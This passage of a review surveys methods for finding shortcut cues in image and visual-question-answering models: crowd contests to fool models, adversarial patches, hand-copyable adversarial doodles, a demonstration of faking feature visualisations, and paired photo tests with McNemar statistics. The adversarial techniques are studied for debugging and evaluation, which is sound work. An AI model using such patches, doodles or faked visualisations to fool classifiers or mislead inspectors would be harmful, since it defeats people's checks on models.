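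Organisers of a new contest will have to distinguish shortcuts from instability. *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (2025) reports that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash often fail after the image shifts by a few pixels or the question is reworded without changing its meaning. A contestant who keeps rewording a question until the model gets it wrong may therefore win without finding a shortcut. Organisers could retest each winning question with several harmless changes and pay only if the model gets most of the versions wrong.

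### What the fooling rates measure

The four contests count attempts in different ways, so their rates can't be ranked against each other.

| Contest | What counts as an attempt | Share that fooled the model |
|---|---|---|
| *Beat the Machine* | A web page that a worker submitted | Over 25% (adult content), 27% (hate speech) |
| CATS4ML | A different photograph and label that a participant submitted | 44.8% for at least one of six models, 6.7% for all six |
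| AdVQA | Every question that a worker put to the model | 36.2% |
| Adversarial VQA | Every question that a worker put to a model | 38.1% |

The CATS4ML rates count ambiguous pairs as failed attempts, so they are lower than the percentages given earlier for all six models and for at least one model. Li and colleagues do not define their verified rate precisely, and it may not be a share of all the questions.

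Only the contests with written questions record failed attempts. A CATS4ML participant could look through hundreds of photographs before submitting one, and a worker in *Beat the Machine* could see the classifier's output and drop a page without submitting it. The success rates for these two therefore measure how well people chose what to submit, and provide little information about how often an attempt to fool the model succeeds.

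A fooling rate also needs a baseline, because a model makes mistakes even when nobody is trying to fool it. MoViE+MCAN scored 73.58 per cent on ordinary VQA v2 questions, about 26 points short of a perfect score, and its fooling rate in AdVQA was 36 per cent. This rough comparison suggests that deliberate attempts made errors only moderately more common. But people scored only 80.78 per cent on the same ordinary questions, so many of the model's lost points may reflect disagreement about the answer. Organisers could get a proper baseline by asking some workers to write ordinary questions and having the same reviewers judge the answers.

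The ten extra answers to each AdVQA question provide a check on the reviewers. Every final question had supposedly fooled MoViE+MCAN, so the model should have scored close to zero if the reviewers had always been right. It scored 13.89 per cent overall, but below 0.2 per cent on questions where all ten people agreed. The doubtful cases are therefore questions on which people differ. Like the second group of CATS4ML raters, the AdVQA reviewers saw the model's answer before judging it, which may have influenced them. Independent answers are the safer human check, although they cost more.

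Li and colleagues recommend that developers report scores on both the team's contest questions and VQA v2. The contest questions show how well a model performs when people are trying to make it fail, while the ordinary questions in VQA v2 give a better idea of how often it fails for other users.

### Steering a tool towards groups of failures

A contest can leave its organisers with thousands of errors and little idea of what they have in common. *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) introduces AdaVision, a tool that helps one person find groups of related failures. The user types a topic, such as "stop sign", and AdaVision fetches the closest matching pictures from LAION-5B, a collection of five billion web images. It matches them using CLIP, a model that turns pictures and text into lists of numbers (vectors) so that a picture lies close to a fitting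 description. AdaVision then runs the model under test on the pictures, and the user marks some of the results as passed, failed or off-topic.

In the next round, AdaVision looks for pictures that fit the topic but also resemble the earlier failures. It picks up to three of the pictures that the user has marked and combines their vectors into one, *f*. If *t* is the vector of the typed topic and *α* the angle between the two, the new search starts from

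q = [sin((1 − λ)α) / sin α] · f + [sin(λα) / sin α] · t

where λ is a random number between 0 and 1. A value near 0 keeps the search close to the earlier pictures, and a value near 1 keeps it close to the topic.

AdaVision picks an earlier picture with probability proportional to 1 + *s* if the model failed on it and 1 − *s* if it passed, where *s* is the model's confidence. It is therefore twice as likely to pick a fully confident error as an error with almost no confidence, and it never picks a fully confident correct answer. This rule directs the search towards confident errors, much as the bonus in *Beat the Machine* directed the workers. AdaVision also sorts new pictures so that likely failures come first, and uses the language model GPT-3 to suggest further topics.

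Gao and colleagues tested AdaVision with 40 people who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning or a related field. Sixteen of them tested the image classifier ViT-H/14, sixteen tested Google's commercial object detector, and eight tested a model that writes captions. Each person did two rounds of 15 to 20 minutes, one with AdaVision and one with a plainer version that searched by topic name alone and offered no suggestions.

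Everyone received a $25 gift card, so the instructions, not the pay, shaped the search. Participants had to find as many topics as possible on which the model failed, and move on once a topic had produced 8 or 10 failures, depending on the task. This kept them from accumulating many failures by repeating one trick, as the "how many?" questions had allowed in AdVQA.

Participants found nearly twice as many failures with AdaVision as with the plainer version. Twenty-eight of the 40 found at least one topic that reached the required number of failures, compared with 16 using the plainer version, and 12 found two or more, compared with one. Some of the failures looked like shortcut learning. ViT-H/14 tended to label pictures of kitchen countertops "microwave" and pictures of witch hats "cauldron", even when the picture contained no microwave or cauldron. Other failures, such as those on stop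 signs partly covered in snow, may just reflect difficult pictures. The human check was weak during these sessions because the person looking for failures also decided what counted as one.

The researchers then tested whether the failures extended to pictures that users had not seen. They searched for new pictures by topic name alone and labelled the first 50 that fitted each topic. ViT-H/14 failed on 28.5 per cent of these on average, compared with 1.3 per cent of pictures found with plain descriptions such as "a photo of a banana". Topics from Domino, a program that automatically groups a model's errors and captions each group, had failure rates of 7 to 9 per cent. This is stronger evidence than a count of what users found, because nobody chose the new pictures for being difficult.

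Finally, Gao and colleagues tried to repair ViT-H/14. They trained one copy further on 600 pictures from 30 failing topics, and another on 600 general pictures of the same six kinds of object. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Test pictures | Before | After general pictures | After pictures from failing topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| New pictures from the failing topics | 72.6 | 82.5 | 91.2 |
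| The same topics, from Google Images | 76.7 | 82.9 | 90.6 |
| 19 contrasting topics | 91.3 | 90.8 | 91.9 |
| ImageNet | 88.4 | 88.5 | 88.4 |

Training on pictures from the failing topics brought an improvement of 18.6 points, but training on general pictures alone brought 9.9. More than half of the improvement may therefore come from training on any additional pictures of objects such as bananas and brooms. The contrasting topics included kitchens with a microwave and witches with a cauldron. The model's accuracy on these did not fall, so it had not simply stopped giving the answers that had been wrong before. The experiment covered six kinds of object and one round of testing and repair, and smaller models may lose more of their existing abilities.

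### Which shortcuts each method can find

People who search existing photographs can find a background that misleads the model if someone has already photographed the object in an unusual place. But they can't test combinations missing from the collection. If every hard hat in it is on a builder's head, searching won't show whether the model recognizes builders by their hats. People may also overlook small details. A contestant could have submitted dozens of horse pictures that the Fisher vector classifier failed to recognize without noticing that they all lacked the source tag.

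People who write questions can find shortcuts that link the wording of a question to an answer. One AdVQA worker asked "Did someone else take this picture?" about a photograph for which the right answer was no, and three models answered yes. The models may tend to answer yes to questions of this form, or they may have misinterpreted the picture. The worker could learn more by asking a similar question about a photograph that someone else clearly took. Because question writers cannot change what the picture shows, they cannot easily test whether models rely on a background or an object as a cue.

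AdaVision works best for cues that have a name and appear in many photographs, such as a kitchen countertop. Users have to describe each topic in words, so the result is already a hypothesis about the cue. The tool is limited by what CLIP can recognise. Gao and colleagues warn that it may not suit medical or satellite images and that retrieval gets worse as descriptions become more complex. It would probably miss a cue like the source tag or the blue padding around the aeroplanes, since few users would think to type it and CLIP may give it little weight.

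Like live play, all these methods usually leave several possible cues in the same picture. A banana on a kitchen countertop may also be smaller in the frame than most bananas in the training data, lit differently, and next to a plate or a kettle. Any of these may lead the model to answer "microwave".

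## Working out which cue the model is using

After collecting fooling examples, investigators have to turn them into a testable claim that names a visible feature and predicts a particular answer. An example is "this model answers 'microwave' when a picture shows a kitchen countertop, whether or not there is a microwave on it".

### Sorting failures into groups

The simplest method is to sort the fooling examples by the wrong answer the model gave, then look for what the pictures in each group have in common. A checklist helps because it is easy to notice only the objects in a picture. *ImageNet-X*, a set of annotations for studying the mistakes of image classifiers, lists pose, background, texture and lighting among the variations that models handle badly. Investigators should describe each group precisely enough for someone else to sort new pictures by the description, for example "bananas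 on a kitchen countertop" rather than "confusing bananas".

A feature shared by the mislabelled pictures is worth testing only if it is less common in the pictures that the model got right. Suppose a model labels 50 pictures of bananas "microwave", and 40 of them show the banana on a countertop. The countertop is worth testing if it appears in only 10 of 50 correctly labelled banana pictures, but it probably isn't the cause if it appears in 40.

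The pattern may also come from the people who made the pictures. If one contestant photographed all 40 bananas at home, the pictures share her lamp and camera as well as her countertop. Investigators can check whether the same description fits failures that other contestants found. They can also use half of the failures to identify a suspected cue and check whether it fits the other half, which guards against a description that fits only the pictures it was based on.

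### Comparing what the model uses with what it should use

Listing what the failed images show may not explain the failures, because the model may have ignored something important. *What Should You Know?* (Sharifi Noorian, Qiu and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that classified a kitchen as a conference room. A heatmap highlighted a chair and the ceiling. The model had missed the microwave, oven, counter and sink, which a person would use to recognize the room as a kitchen.

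The researchers built Scalpel-HS, a system that collects both sides of this comparison from online workers. To save effort, it first groups similar pictures and picks one from each group for the workers to examine. It represents every picture as a vector based on the objects in it and how those objects relate, then chooses representatives that are as close as possible to the other pictures.

In one task, workers specify which cues the model should use. A program lists the objects in the picture and the relations between them, such as "oven in room". It identifies only 33 per cent of objects and 59 per cent of relations correctly, so workers first delete its mistakes. They then rate the relevance of each remaining item from 1 to 20, add anything missing, and tick the smallest set of items that would identify the room. In the other task, workers see a heatmap of the model's decision, draw boxes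 around the highlighted objects, name them, and rate their relevance.

Scalpel-HS then combines the answers into short descriptions. "Kitchen, −oven, conference room" means the model mistook a kitchen for a conference room and missed the oven. "Conference room, +sofa, living room" means it mistook a conference room for a living room and focused on the sofa. Investigators could test the second description by hiding the sofa to see whether the error disappears, but they would need to make the oven more prominent to test the first.

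Finally, Scalpel-HS searches for more errors of the same kind. If a representative picture is an unknown unknown, the system flags the other pictures in its group on which the model's confidence is above a threshold. Sharifi Noorian and colleagues report that this improved detection of unknown unknowns by 31 per cent over the best earlier method, and that it found two to three times as many unknown unknowns as workers had annotated pictures.

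These figures measure how well the system finds errors, so the descriptions could still be wrong about the causes. A worker who sees a highlighted sofa will write "sofa", but the model may be responding to the colour of the fabric or the shape of the cushions. The system also assumes that the model fails on similar pictures for the same reason.

### Asking people to contradict a rule

Investigators can also guess the model's rule and ask people to break it. Vandenhof and Law (2019) tested this approach on text in *Contradict the Machine*. A program takes the inputs that the model confidently assigns to a category and summarises them in short rules, which mention only whether a feature is present or absent. For a classifier of film reviews, a rule might be "if the review contains 'best' and does not contain 'bad', the model will classify it as positive".

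Each worker receives a rule and a review that fits it and that the model has confidently labeled positive. If the review is actually negative, the worker reports it, and the system has found an unknown unknown. If it is positive, the worker tries to rewrite it to make it negative while still fitting the rule. "The best thing about this film is that it ends" would qualify. A worker who can't think of a way to do this rejects the task.

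The system tracks how often each rule leads to an error. It usually shows workers the rules that look most productive, but occasionally tries others. It scores one point for every unknown unknown and subtracts the cost of the worker's time.

Vandenhof and Law tested Contradict the Machine with workers on Mechanical Turk and three collections of text. They used a simple classifier that gives each word a weight, and removed a cluster of similar texts from its training data so that there would be confident errors to find. Contradict the Machine scored higher than an algorithm that only selects existing texts for people to check, by 67.5 per cent on film reviews, 32.1 per cent on food reviews and 68.5 per cent on text messages.

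Letting workers write new examples would have produced some of this gain even without rules, so the researchers also ran a version that showed none. It did much worse on the food reviews and text messages, but not on the film reviews, where the rules had described the classifier correctly in only 60.7 per cent of the cases they covered. Choosing the rules at random instead of by past success made little difference.

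To adapt the method to pictures, investigators would need a list of features to build the rules from. Given the rule "if there is a hard hat, the model will answer 'builder'", a worker could submit a photograph of a politician visiting a building site. If the model answers "builder", the worker has found an error that fits the rule. If it doesn't, the rule describes the model poorly and investigators should revise it. But the rules can only include features that somebody has listed, so this method, like AdaVision, would probably miss a cue such as the source tag.

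### From computed patches to natural objects

Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, used a computer to propose the feature. Their method starts from two categories, such as "bee" and "fly", and computes a square patch that makes a classifier label pictures of bees as flies. It does this by adjusting the internal values of an image generator, a program that turns lists of numbers into realistic pictures. The resulting patches tend to contain shapes that people can describe, whereas adjusting the pixels directly would produce patches that look like noise.

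The procedure pastes the patch at random positions into many pictures of bees, measures the probability the classifier gives to "fly", and adjusts the generator to raise that probability. By default the patch covers a sixteenth of the picture. Because it has to work in many pictures and positions, it can't depend on the details of one photograph. A person then looks through several patches for anything that resembles a real object, finds photographs of that object, and pastes them into pictures of bees.

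The patches for bees and flies contained coloured circles, which suggested a traffic light. The classifier was 55 per cent confident that one picture showed a bee. After the researchers pasted in a traffic light, it was 97 per cent confident that the picture showed a fly, which was not a defensible answer, as "traffic light" would have been.

A patch may fool the model for a reason that people can't see. The effect could come from a faint pattern inside the coloured circles rather than from the circles themselves. A photograph of a traffic light is unlikely to contain the same pattern, so its success is evidence that the visible circles contribute. It doesn't show which property of the traffic light is responsible. Pasting in a grey traffic light, or three coloured balls, would help to separate colour from shape.

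Casper and colleagues call their evaluation a proof of concept. For each of four combinations of categories, they show the six edited pictures, out of 50, in which the classifier's confidence in the wrong answer rose the most. For three of the four combinations, they also allowed themselves to try ten different objects. The pictures show that the errors exist, but the average over those six isn't a flip rate. To measure one, investigators would have to choose the object using one set of pictures and report every result on another.

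The patches also worked when printed. The researchers made 100 patches designed not to resemble the target category, printed the ten that worked best, and photographed each beside nine everyday objects, such as a banana and a toaster. The classifier's average confidence in the wrong category was 31 per cent, although the results varied widely. Like other adversarial examples, patches computed on some models sometimes fool another model, so people who see only a model's outputs may still be able to use the method.

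### Strokes that people can copy

A cue is easier to test if a person can add it by hand. In *Adversarial Doodles*, Nara and Matsui (2023) computed thin black curves that made a classifier mislabel a picture, then asked people to copy the curves by hand. They used two classifiers they had trained to sort pictures into 101 categories, ResNet-50 (92 per cent accurate) and ViT-B/32 (95 per cent).

For each picture, the program starts with one or three random curves and moves the points that define them to lower the classifier's confidence in the right answer. Nobody copies a drawing perfectly, so the program also shifts and distorts the curves at random while it works, and keeps only curves that fool the classifier despite these changes. Once it succeeds, it makes the curves as small as it can. If it fails, it starts again, up to three times.

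For each classifier, the researchers tried this on 400 pictures it had labelled correctly. They then gave the successful doodles to 20 people aged 32 to 68, who copied them freehand onto the same pictures with ordinary image-editing software.

| Classifier | Curves | Pictures | Fooled by the computed doodle | Fooled by the hand-drawn copy | Copies that worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1 | 400 | 64 | 52 | 81% |
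| ResNet-50 | 3 | 400 | 247 | 208 | 84% |
| ViT-B/32 | 1 | 400 | 53 | 35 | 66% |
| ViT-B/32 | 3 | 400 | 171 | 131 | 77% |

People copied only doodles that had already worked, so the last column measures how well a doodle still works when copied. Across all the pictures, three hand-drawn curves fooled ResNet-50 in 52 per cent of cases and ViT-B/32 in 33 per cent. Random strokes of the same length would be a useful comparison, since any scribble might fool the model on some of these pictures. Checking whether people can still recognise the pictures would also help, because Nara and Matsui acknowledge that the doodles sometimes make them hard to interpret.

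Nara and Matsui then looked for doodles they could describe in words. Three small circles on a helicopter made ResNet-50 label it "airplane", one curve on a leopard's body changed the label to "mayfly", and one line on a wrench changed it to "umbrella". They drew similar strokes on other pictures in these categories, without computing anything, and show several that fooled the classifier. These examples suggest a general weakness, but it is unclear how general because there is no count of the strokes that didn't work.

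A doodle can fool the classifier by covering a feature or by adding one. In one picture, a stroke hid the part of a crab that a heatmap had highlighted. The highlighted area moved to one of the crab's legs, and the classifier answered "ant". Nara and Matsui suggest that the leg looked like an ant's. Investigators could check this by covering the same part with a plain patch, which would hide it without adding a line.

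The doodles were also fairly specific to one model. Fewer than 30 per cent of the hand-drawn doodles that had fooled one classifier also fooled the other.

### Whether people can guess the cue unaided

All these methods would be less necessary if people could tell what had misled a model by looking at the picture. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, concluded that people are surprisingly good at a related task, guessing which label a neural network gave an image it had misclassified. They ran eight experiments with 1,800 people recruited on Mechanical Turk, most of whom did this task.

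In the first experiment, participants saw 48 abstract-looking patterns that a program had generated to fool the network AlexNet. For each pattern, they chose between the network's label and one taken at random from another image. They picked the network's label 74 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50 per cent. In other experiments they chose between the network's first and second choices, or from all 48 labels at once. One group was asked only "What is this?", with no mention of the machine, and gave similar answers.

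Zhou and Firestone mostly reported the share of participants who agreed with the machine more often than chance. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected that this reveals little about how often participants agreed with it. They reanalysed the data and calculated the average share of images on which a participant chose the machine's label.

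| What participants did | Participants above chance | Average agreement | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose between the machine's label and a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Chose between the machine's first and second choices | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Guessed the machine's label from 48 options | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Answered "What is this?" from 48 options | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
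| Matched a label to one of 8 images resembling television static | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Guessed which digit the machine saw in an altered digit | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Guessed the label of a photograph with a small patch of noise | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| Guessed the label of a 3D object with an altered surface | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

The difference is greatest in the experiments with 48 labels. Someone who guesses at random on 48 images will match the machine once on average. Zhou and Firestone counted participants with two or more matches as above chance, along with half of those with exactly one. About 26 per cent of random guessers would get at least two matches and 37 per cent exactly one, so this method would count roughly 45 per cent of them as agreeing with the machine. None of the 335 participants in these two experiments matched the machine on half or more of the images.

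Dujmović and colleagues argue that most of the remaining agreement came from educated guesses and from a few images that resemble their label, such as one of a chain-link fence. One image contained a bright orange curve, which the network labelled "volcano". If the alternatives are random, "volcano" may be the only label that suggests something orange. They therefore gave one group alternatives that fitted equally well, in this case "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". Across ten images, this group agreed with the network 28.5 per cent of the time, close to the 25 per cent expected by chance, while a group given random alternatives agreed 49.8 per cent of the time.

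The choice of images also mattered. For each of ten categories, Dujmović and colleagues compared the image people found most like the category with the one they found least like it. The network was equally confident about both, but people agreed with its labels well above chance for the first set and below chance for the second. People did no better than chance on static-like images that the researchers generated themselves. An earlier 2019 paper, *Humans Cannot Decipher Adversarial Images*, also found that agreement could be well above or well below chance depending on the experimental design.

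Zhou and Firestone had anticipated some of this. They doubted that anyone could see a gibbon in the altered panda, and suggested that the limits of human eyesight might explain such cases. They also pointed out that a network can only choose from a fixed list of labels, so it is fair to give people a list. Dujmović and colleagues reply that the network was over 99 per cent confident when choosing from 1,000 labels, while people were unsure when choosing from four. They also don't think eyesight explains the difference, because the same algorithm produced some images that people could match to the network's label and others that they could not.

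The dispute is mainly about whether human and machine vision are alike. For finding cues, the reanalysis is more useful, because investigators rarely have a short list that is sure to contain the right answer. People can often narrow the possibilities by colour or texture, which is a good way to produce candidate cues. Their agreement on one candidate is weak evidence, especially if several others would fit the picture equally well. Guessing a label is also easier in one respect than identifying a cue, since two people can both guess "volcano" while disagreeing about whether the network used colour or shape.

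Practice may help, since participants in the experiment with television static did better on later images than on earlier ones. Explanations may help too. In *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images*, Folke, Li and colleagues (2021) started from their earlier finding that people tend to assume an AI makes decisions as they do. Heatmaps and example pictures each helped participants catch the AI's errors, but the two benefits did not add together when participants were given both.

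### How an explanation can mislead

An explanation method can give a wrong account of the model. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) examines feature visualisation, which is meant to show what one unit of a neural network detects. A program starts with random noise and changes the pixels until the unit responds as strongly as possible. If the resulting picture is full of feathers, people conclude that the unit detects feathers.

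The researchers first showed that someone with access to a network can fake its feature visualisations. They added a small circuit containing a detector that distinguishes photographs from the artificial images produced during visualisation. The circuit passes on the signal from a unit that responds to feathers when the network processes a photograph, and from a unit that responds to doughnuts when it processes an artificial image. The visualisation therefore shows doughnuts, although the altered unit responds to feathers in photographs. Doing this to the whole final layer reduced the network's accuracy on ImageNet only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent.

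Such tampering may be rare, so the researchers also examined an ordinary network, Inception-V1. If a visualisation for "cat" explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate much the same units as photographs of cats. The researchers scaled similarity so that two photographs of the same category score 1 and two of different categories score 0. In roughly the first two-thirds of the network's layers, the visualisations scored close to 0, meaning that the activations for a "cat" visualisation resembled those for a photograph of a pizza about as much as those for a photograph of a cat. The similarity increased only in the last third.

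Feature visualisation also has a mathematical limit. It finds the input that gives a unit its highest value, and sometimes the one that gives it its lowest, but many different functions share these points and behave differently everywhere else. Geirhos and colleagues prove that, for a general neural network, knowing these points cannot guarantee a better prediction of the unit's response to a new picture than guessing halfway between the two values. For example, an accurate visualisation of a builder in a hard hat may not reveal how the unit responds to a builder without one.

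The researchers recommend feature visualisation for exploring a network, but not for confirming conclusions about it. Heatmaps need similar care because many early methods failed simple checks, as Geirhos and colleagues note, although researchers now understand better when to rely on them. Even an accurate heatmap shows only where in the image the model found a cue, so people still have to decide what the cue was. If the heatmap highlights a hard hat, the cue could be the hat, the colour yellow or a round, shiny surface.

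Some methods avoid this ambiguity by asking people to define the concept first. The *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes concept activation vectors, which measure how sensitive a model is to a concept such as "striped" or "snowy". They can help rank possible cues, but only those that someone has already thought of.

### Whether explanations reveal unexpected shortcuts

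An explanation is most valuable when it reveals a cue nobody suspected, but this is harder to study than whether people can recognise a familiar one. In the user study for *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), participants looked for misleading features in two classifiers designed to explain their answers. One, PIP-Net, showed each feature as ten small image patches, and participants marked the features that did not focus on the right object. The other listed the concepts it had used, and participants marked any that seemed irrelevant.

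The participants had a lot of help. The instructions explained shortcut learning and gave the example of a model that recognises wolves by the snow behind them. For the classifier that used words, the researchers had also added some likely shortcuts to its list of concepts. The task therefore tests whether people can recognise a shortcut when it is shown to them in readable form. It also depends on what they consider relevant, and someone who marks every background as a shortcut will reject some backgrounds that are legitimate evidence.

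*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) instead uses pairs of pictures, each made up of an original and a version that a program has altered to change the classifier's answer. If changing only the hat switches the answer from "builder" to "cyclist", the classifier is probably relying on the hat. A person acting as the "teacher" then decides whether to add the altered picture to the training data. For comparison, the researchers included a teacher that decided at random, which shows whether the judgements matter or any extra pictures would do. But in most of the experiments the teacher was another neural network, and the researchers had planted the misleading correlations themselves.

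Planted shortcuts make these studies easier to score because the researchers know the right answer, but they don't show whether people would notice something as unexpected as the source tag. To find out, researchers could give one group the model's explanations and another group only the pictures and outputs, then ask both to name the cues they suspect. They could then test every suggestion and count how many change the model's answers. The comparison group is essential because people may find many of the same cues without an explanation.

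Software can check long lists of possible cues with less effort. *SpurLens* (2025) tests models that answer questions about pictures. For each object that the model should recognise, it lists other items that might appear nearby and uses a separate detector to find them in the pictures. It then compares how well the model recognises the object with and without each item present, and selects the item that makes the greatest difference. A large difference could still have another cause. For example, a model may recognise fire hydrants more often beside a pavement because hydrants elsewhere are half hidden by grass.

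## Removing or faking one cue while the truth stays the same

Investigators can photograph the same person or object with and without the suspected cue, whereas SpurLens compares different pictures. If the true answer stays the same, a change in the model's answer should come from the cue, from other effects of altering the picture, or from chance.

The following example and its numbers are fictional. A classifier decides whether a photograph shows a construction worker, and investigators suspect that it relies on the hard hat. They put hard hats on office workers (an imitation test) and take them off construction workers (a suppression test).

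### Taking the photographs

The investigators first decide what makes an answer true. Here it is the person's job, which a hat doesn't change. But a photograph doesn't show a job directly, and an office worker posing in a hard hat on a building site would fool both the classifier and most people. The photographs of office workers therefore need enough other evidence, such as a suit and a desk, for strangers to answer correctly despite the hat. Builders who take their hats off also need to keep their work clothes and tools in view. The investigators then check whether people can answer correctly from the finished photographs.

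Each person then poses with and without the hat in the same spot, with the same expression, lighting and camera. The order should vary from person to person, so that the hat does not always coincide with fading light or a tired face. It also helps to take a second photograph of each person with nothing changed, to measure how often the classifier's answer changes anyway.

Ganel, Sofer and Goodale (2022), in *Biases in human perception of facial age are present and more exaggerated*, used real photographs in this way to study how a smile affects estimates of age. Between 2020 and 2022, they gave 21 age-estimation systems pictures of 240 people, each shown both with a neutral expression and with a smile, and compared the systems' estimates with those of 30 students. Each student saw only one picture of each person, so that memory of one picture could not influence the estimate for the other.

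For people aged 20 to 40, a smile added 2.4 years to the systems' estimates on average and 1.1 years to the students'. For people over 60, it lowered the systems' estimates by about 1.2 years. An average over all ages would have hidden much of this difference, so researchers should also report results for separate groups. The pairs isolate the smile, but a smile changes the eyes, cheeks and mouth together. Ganel and colleagues attribute the effect to wrinkles around the eyes, but testing that explanation would require changing only the wrinkles.

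### Adding a control change

A hard hat covers the hair, shades the face and changes the outline of the head. Any of these might cause the classifier to make a mistake, so the investigators also photograph the office workers in a baseball cap. As a control for the builders, they photograph them with their gloves off and their hard hats on. This control is weaker because gloves are smaller than a hat and further from the face. Also photographing each builder in a baseball cap would help to show whether mistakes come from the missing hard hat or just from the bare head.

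Investigators often edit existing photographs instead because this is cheaper, but the editing itself leaves traces. For *Noise or Signal* (2020), Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues cut objects out of ImageNet pictures and pasted them onto new backgrounds. They sorted the objects into nine broad categories, such as dogs, birds and vehicles. One network correctly classified 96.2 per cent of the original pictures, but only 76.3 per cent when the new background came from a random category.

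As a control, the researchers also pasted each object onto a background from another picture of the same category, and the network was right 82.3 per cent of the time. The misleading category of the background therefore accounts for only 6.0 points of the 19.9-point drop. The rest comes from rough edges and other effects of the swap. Across five networks trained on ImageNet, accuracy differed by 6.0 to 13.6 points between the two kinds of swap.

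Removing a cue by editing is harder than adding one, because something has to fill the gap. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, warn that blacking out the pixels may bias the result. A program that paints in a plausible replacement may bring the cue back. Xiao and colleagues avoided such programs for this reason, citing the example of one that has learned to fill a hole in a picture of a flower with an insect. Removing the cue physically, such as by taking off a hat before the photo is taken, avoids both problems.

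### Calculating the cue effect

Suppose the investigators photograph 200 office workers and 200 builders. The classifier correctly rejects 190 of the office workers when they are bareheaded, and correctly recognises 180 of the builders in full gear. The other 30 people drop out, because the flip rate counts only people the classifier had right. The cue effect is the difference between two flip rates:

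cue effect = flip rate under the cue change − flip rate under the control change

| Test | People the classifier had right | Flips after the cue change | Flips after the control change | Cue effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, with office workers | 190 | 133 in a hard hat (70%) | 19 in a baseball cap (10%) | 60 points |
| Suppression, with builders | 180 | 108 without the hard hat (60%) | 9 without gloves (5%) | 55 points |

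If the investigators had not tested the baseball cap, they would have reported that hard hats fool the classifier in 70 per cent of cases and missed that an ordinary cap fools it in 10 per cent. Subtracting the cap's flip rate can also remove too much. If many builders in the training pictures wore baseball caps, the cap is itself a weak cue for builders, and the cue effect understates how much the classifier relies on headgear. Investigators should therefore choose a control that is about equally common in both categories, and report both flip rates as well as the difference.

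### When only one of the two effects is large

In this example, the hat is often enough to make the classifier answer "construction worker", and the classifier often fails to give that answer for builders without one. One effect can be large without the other. If only the imitation effect were large, the hat would be enough on its own, but the classifier could also recognise builders by their tools or vests. Removing the hat would then make little difference, and investigators who ran only a suppression test would wrongly conclude that the hat did not matter.

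If the suppression effect alone were large, the classifier would need both the hat and other signs of a builder. It would miss builders without hats, but an office worker could not fool it by putting on a hat.

Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar (2021), in *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations*, found that a tennis racket classifier relied on people in the picture. They took pictures with both a racket and people and covered the people with grey boxes, which changed the classifier's prediction 63 per cent of the time. In unedited pictures, it detected 86.6 per cent of rackets when a person was present and 41.2 per cent when nobody was. But in pictures without a racket, having a person present changed its accuracy by only 0.5 points. The classifier usually needs a person to detect a racket, but it rarely reports a racket just because somebody is there.

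The figures for unedited pictures come from different photographs, and a racket without a player may be harder to see for other reasons, such as being in a bag. The grey boxes avoid this problem because they leave the rest of the picture unchanged, but a box over a player may also hide the hand on the racket. Putting boxes of the same size over other parts of the picture would show how much of the 63 per cent comes from simply covering part of the picture.

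A cue can also appear to have little effect in one direction because the scores started far from the threshold. If the classifier gives most office workers a score of 2 per cent and its threshold is 50 per cent, a hat that raises the score to 45 per cent does not change its answer for any of them. Investigators can detect this by recording the scores as well as the answers.

### Comparing results for the same people

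Every office worker appears in both the hard hat and the baseball cap, so the two sets of flips are not independent. If someone already looks a little like a builder, the label may flip in both. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) explains that the analysis of matched pairs has to allow for this dependence.

McNemar's test does so by leaving out everyone for whom the two changes had the same result. It uses only the number of people who flip in the hat but not the cap, *b*, and the number who flip in the cap but not the hat, *c*. If the hat and the cap were equally likely to cause a flip, each of these people would have an even chance of falling into either group. The test measures how far the counts depart from an even split:

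(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*)

With enough people, a result above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5 per cent of the time. Suppose 15 of the office workers flip in both the hat and the cap. Then 118 flip only in the hat and 4 only in the cap, and the result is 114² / 122, or about 107. The effect is so large that the result would be clear whatever the overlap.

When the effect is smaller, the result can depend on how many people flip after both changes. Suppose that, among 100 people, 30 flip after the cue change and 20 after the control change. If the 20 are all among the 30, then *b* is 10, *c* is 0 and the result is 10, which is unlikely to be chance. If nobody flips after both changes, *b* is 30, *c* is 20 and the result is only 2, which chance could easily produce. The totals are the same in both cases, so investigators should publish the paired counts as well.

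For small samples, Fagerland and colleagues recommend a variant called the mid-p test, which calculates the probability from coin-toss odds and counts only half the probability of the result observed. In one of their examples, a study of 21 children, a lung condition appeared in seven children after a transplant and disappeared in one. The standard test gives a p-value of 0.034 and the traditional exact test 0.070, on opposite sides of the usual 0.05 limit. The mid-p test gives 0.039. Across 9,595 scenarios with no real difference, the mid-p test's false alarm rate never exceeded 5 per cent. The exact test was so strict that it would often miss real effects.

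None of these tests shows whether the cue is the hat's shape, colour or shine.

### Drawing stubble on children's faces

Age checks suit an imitation test because some of the people they assess want to look older. In a survey of UK children cited in Biometric Update's *Basic visual manipulations can fool some FAE, but there’s a solution*, 46 per cent thought the checks were easy to bypass. *Facial Age Estimation* (2025), a research roadmap, lists cosmetics, facial hair, glasses and hats among the things that can mislead age estimators. It also warns that testing of age estimators lags behind testing of systems that verify identity.

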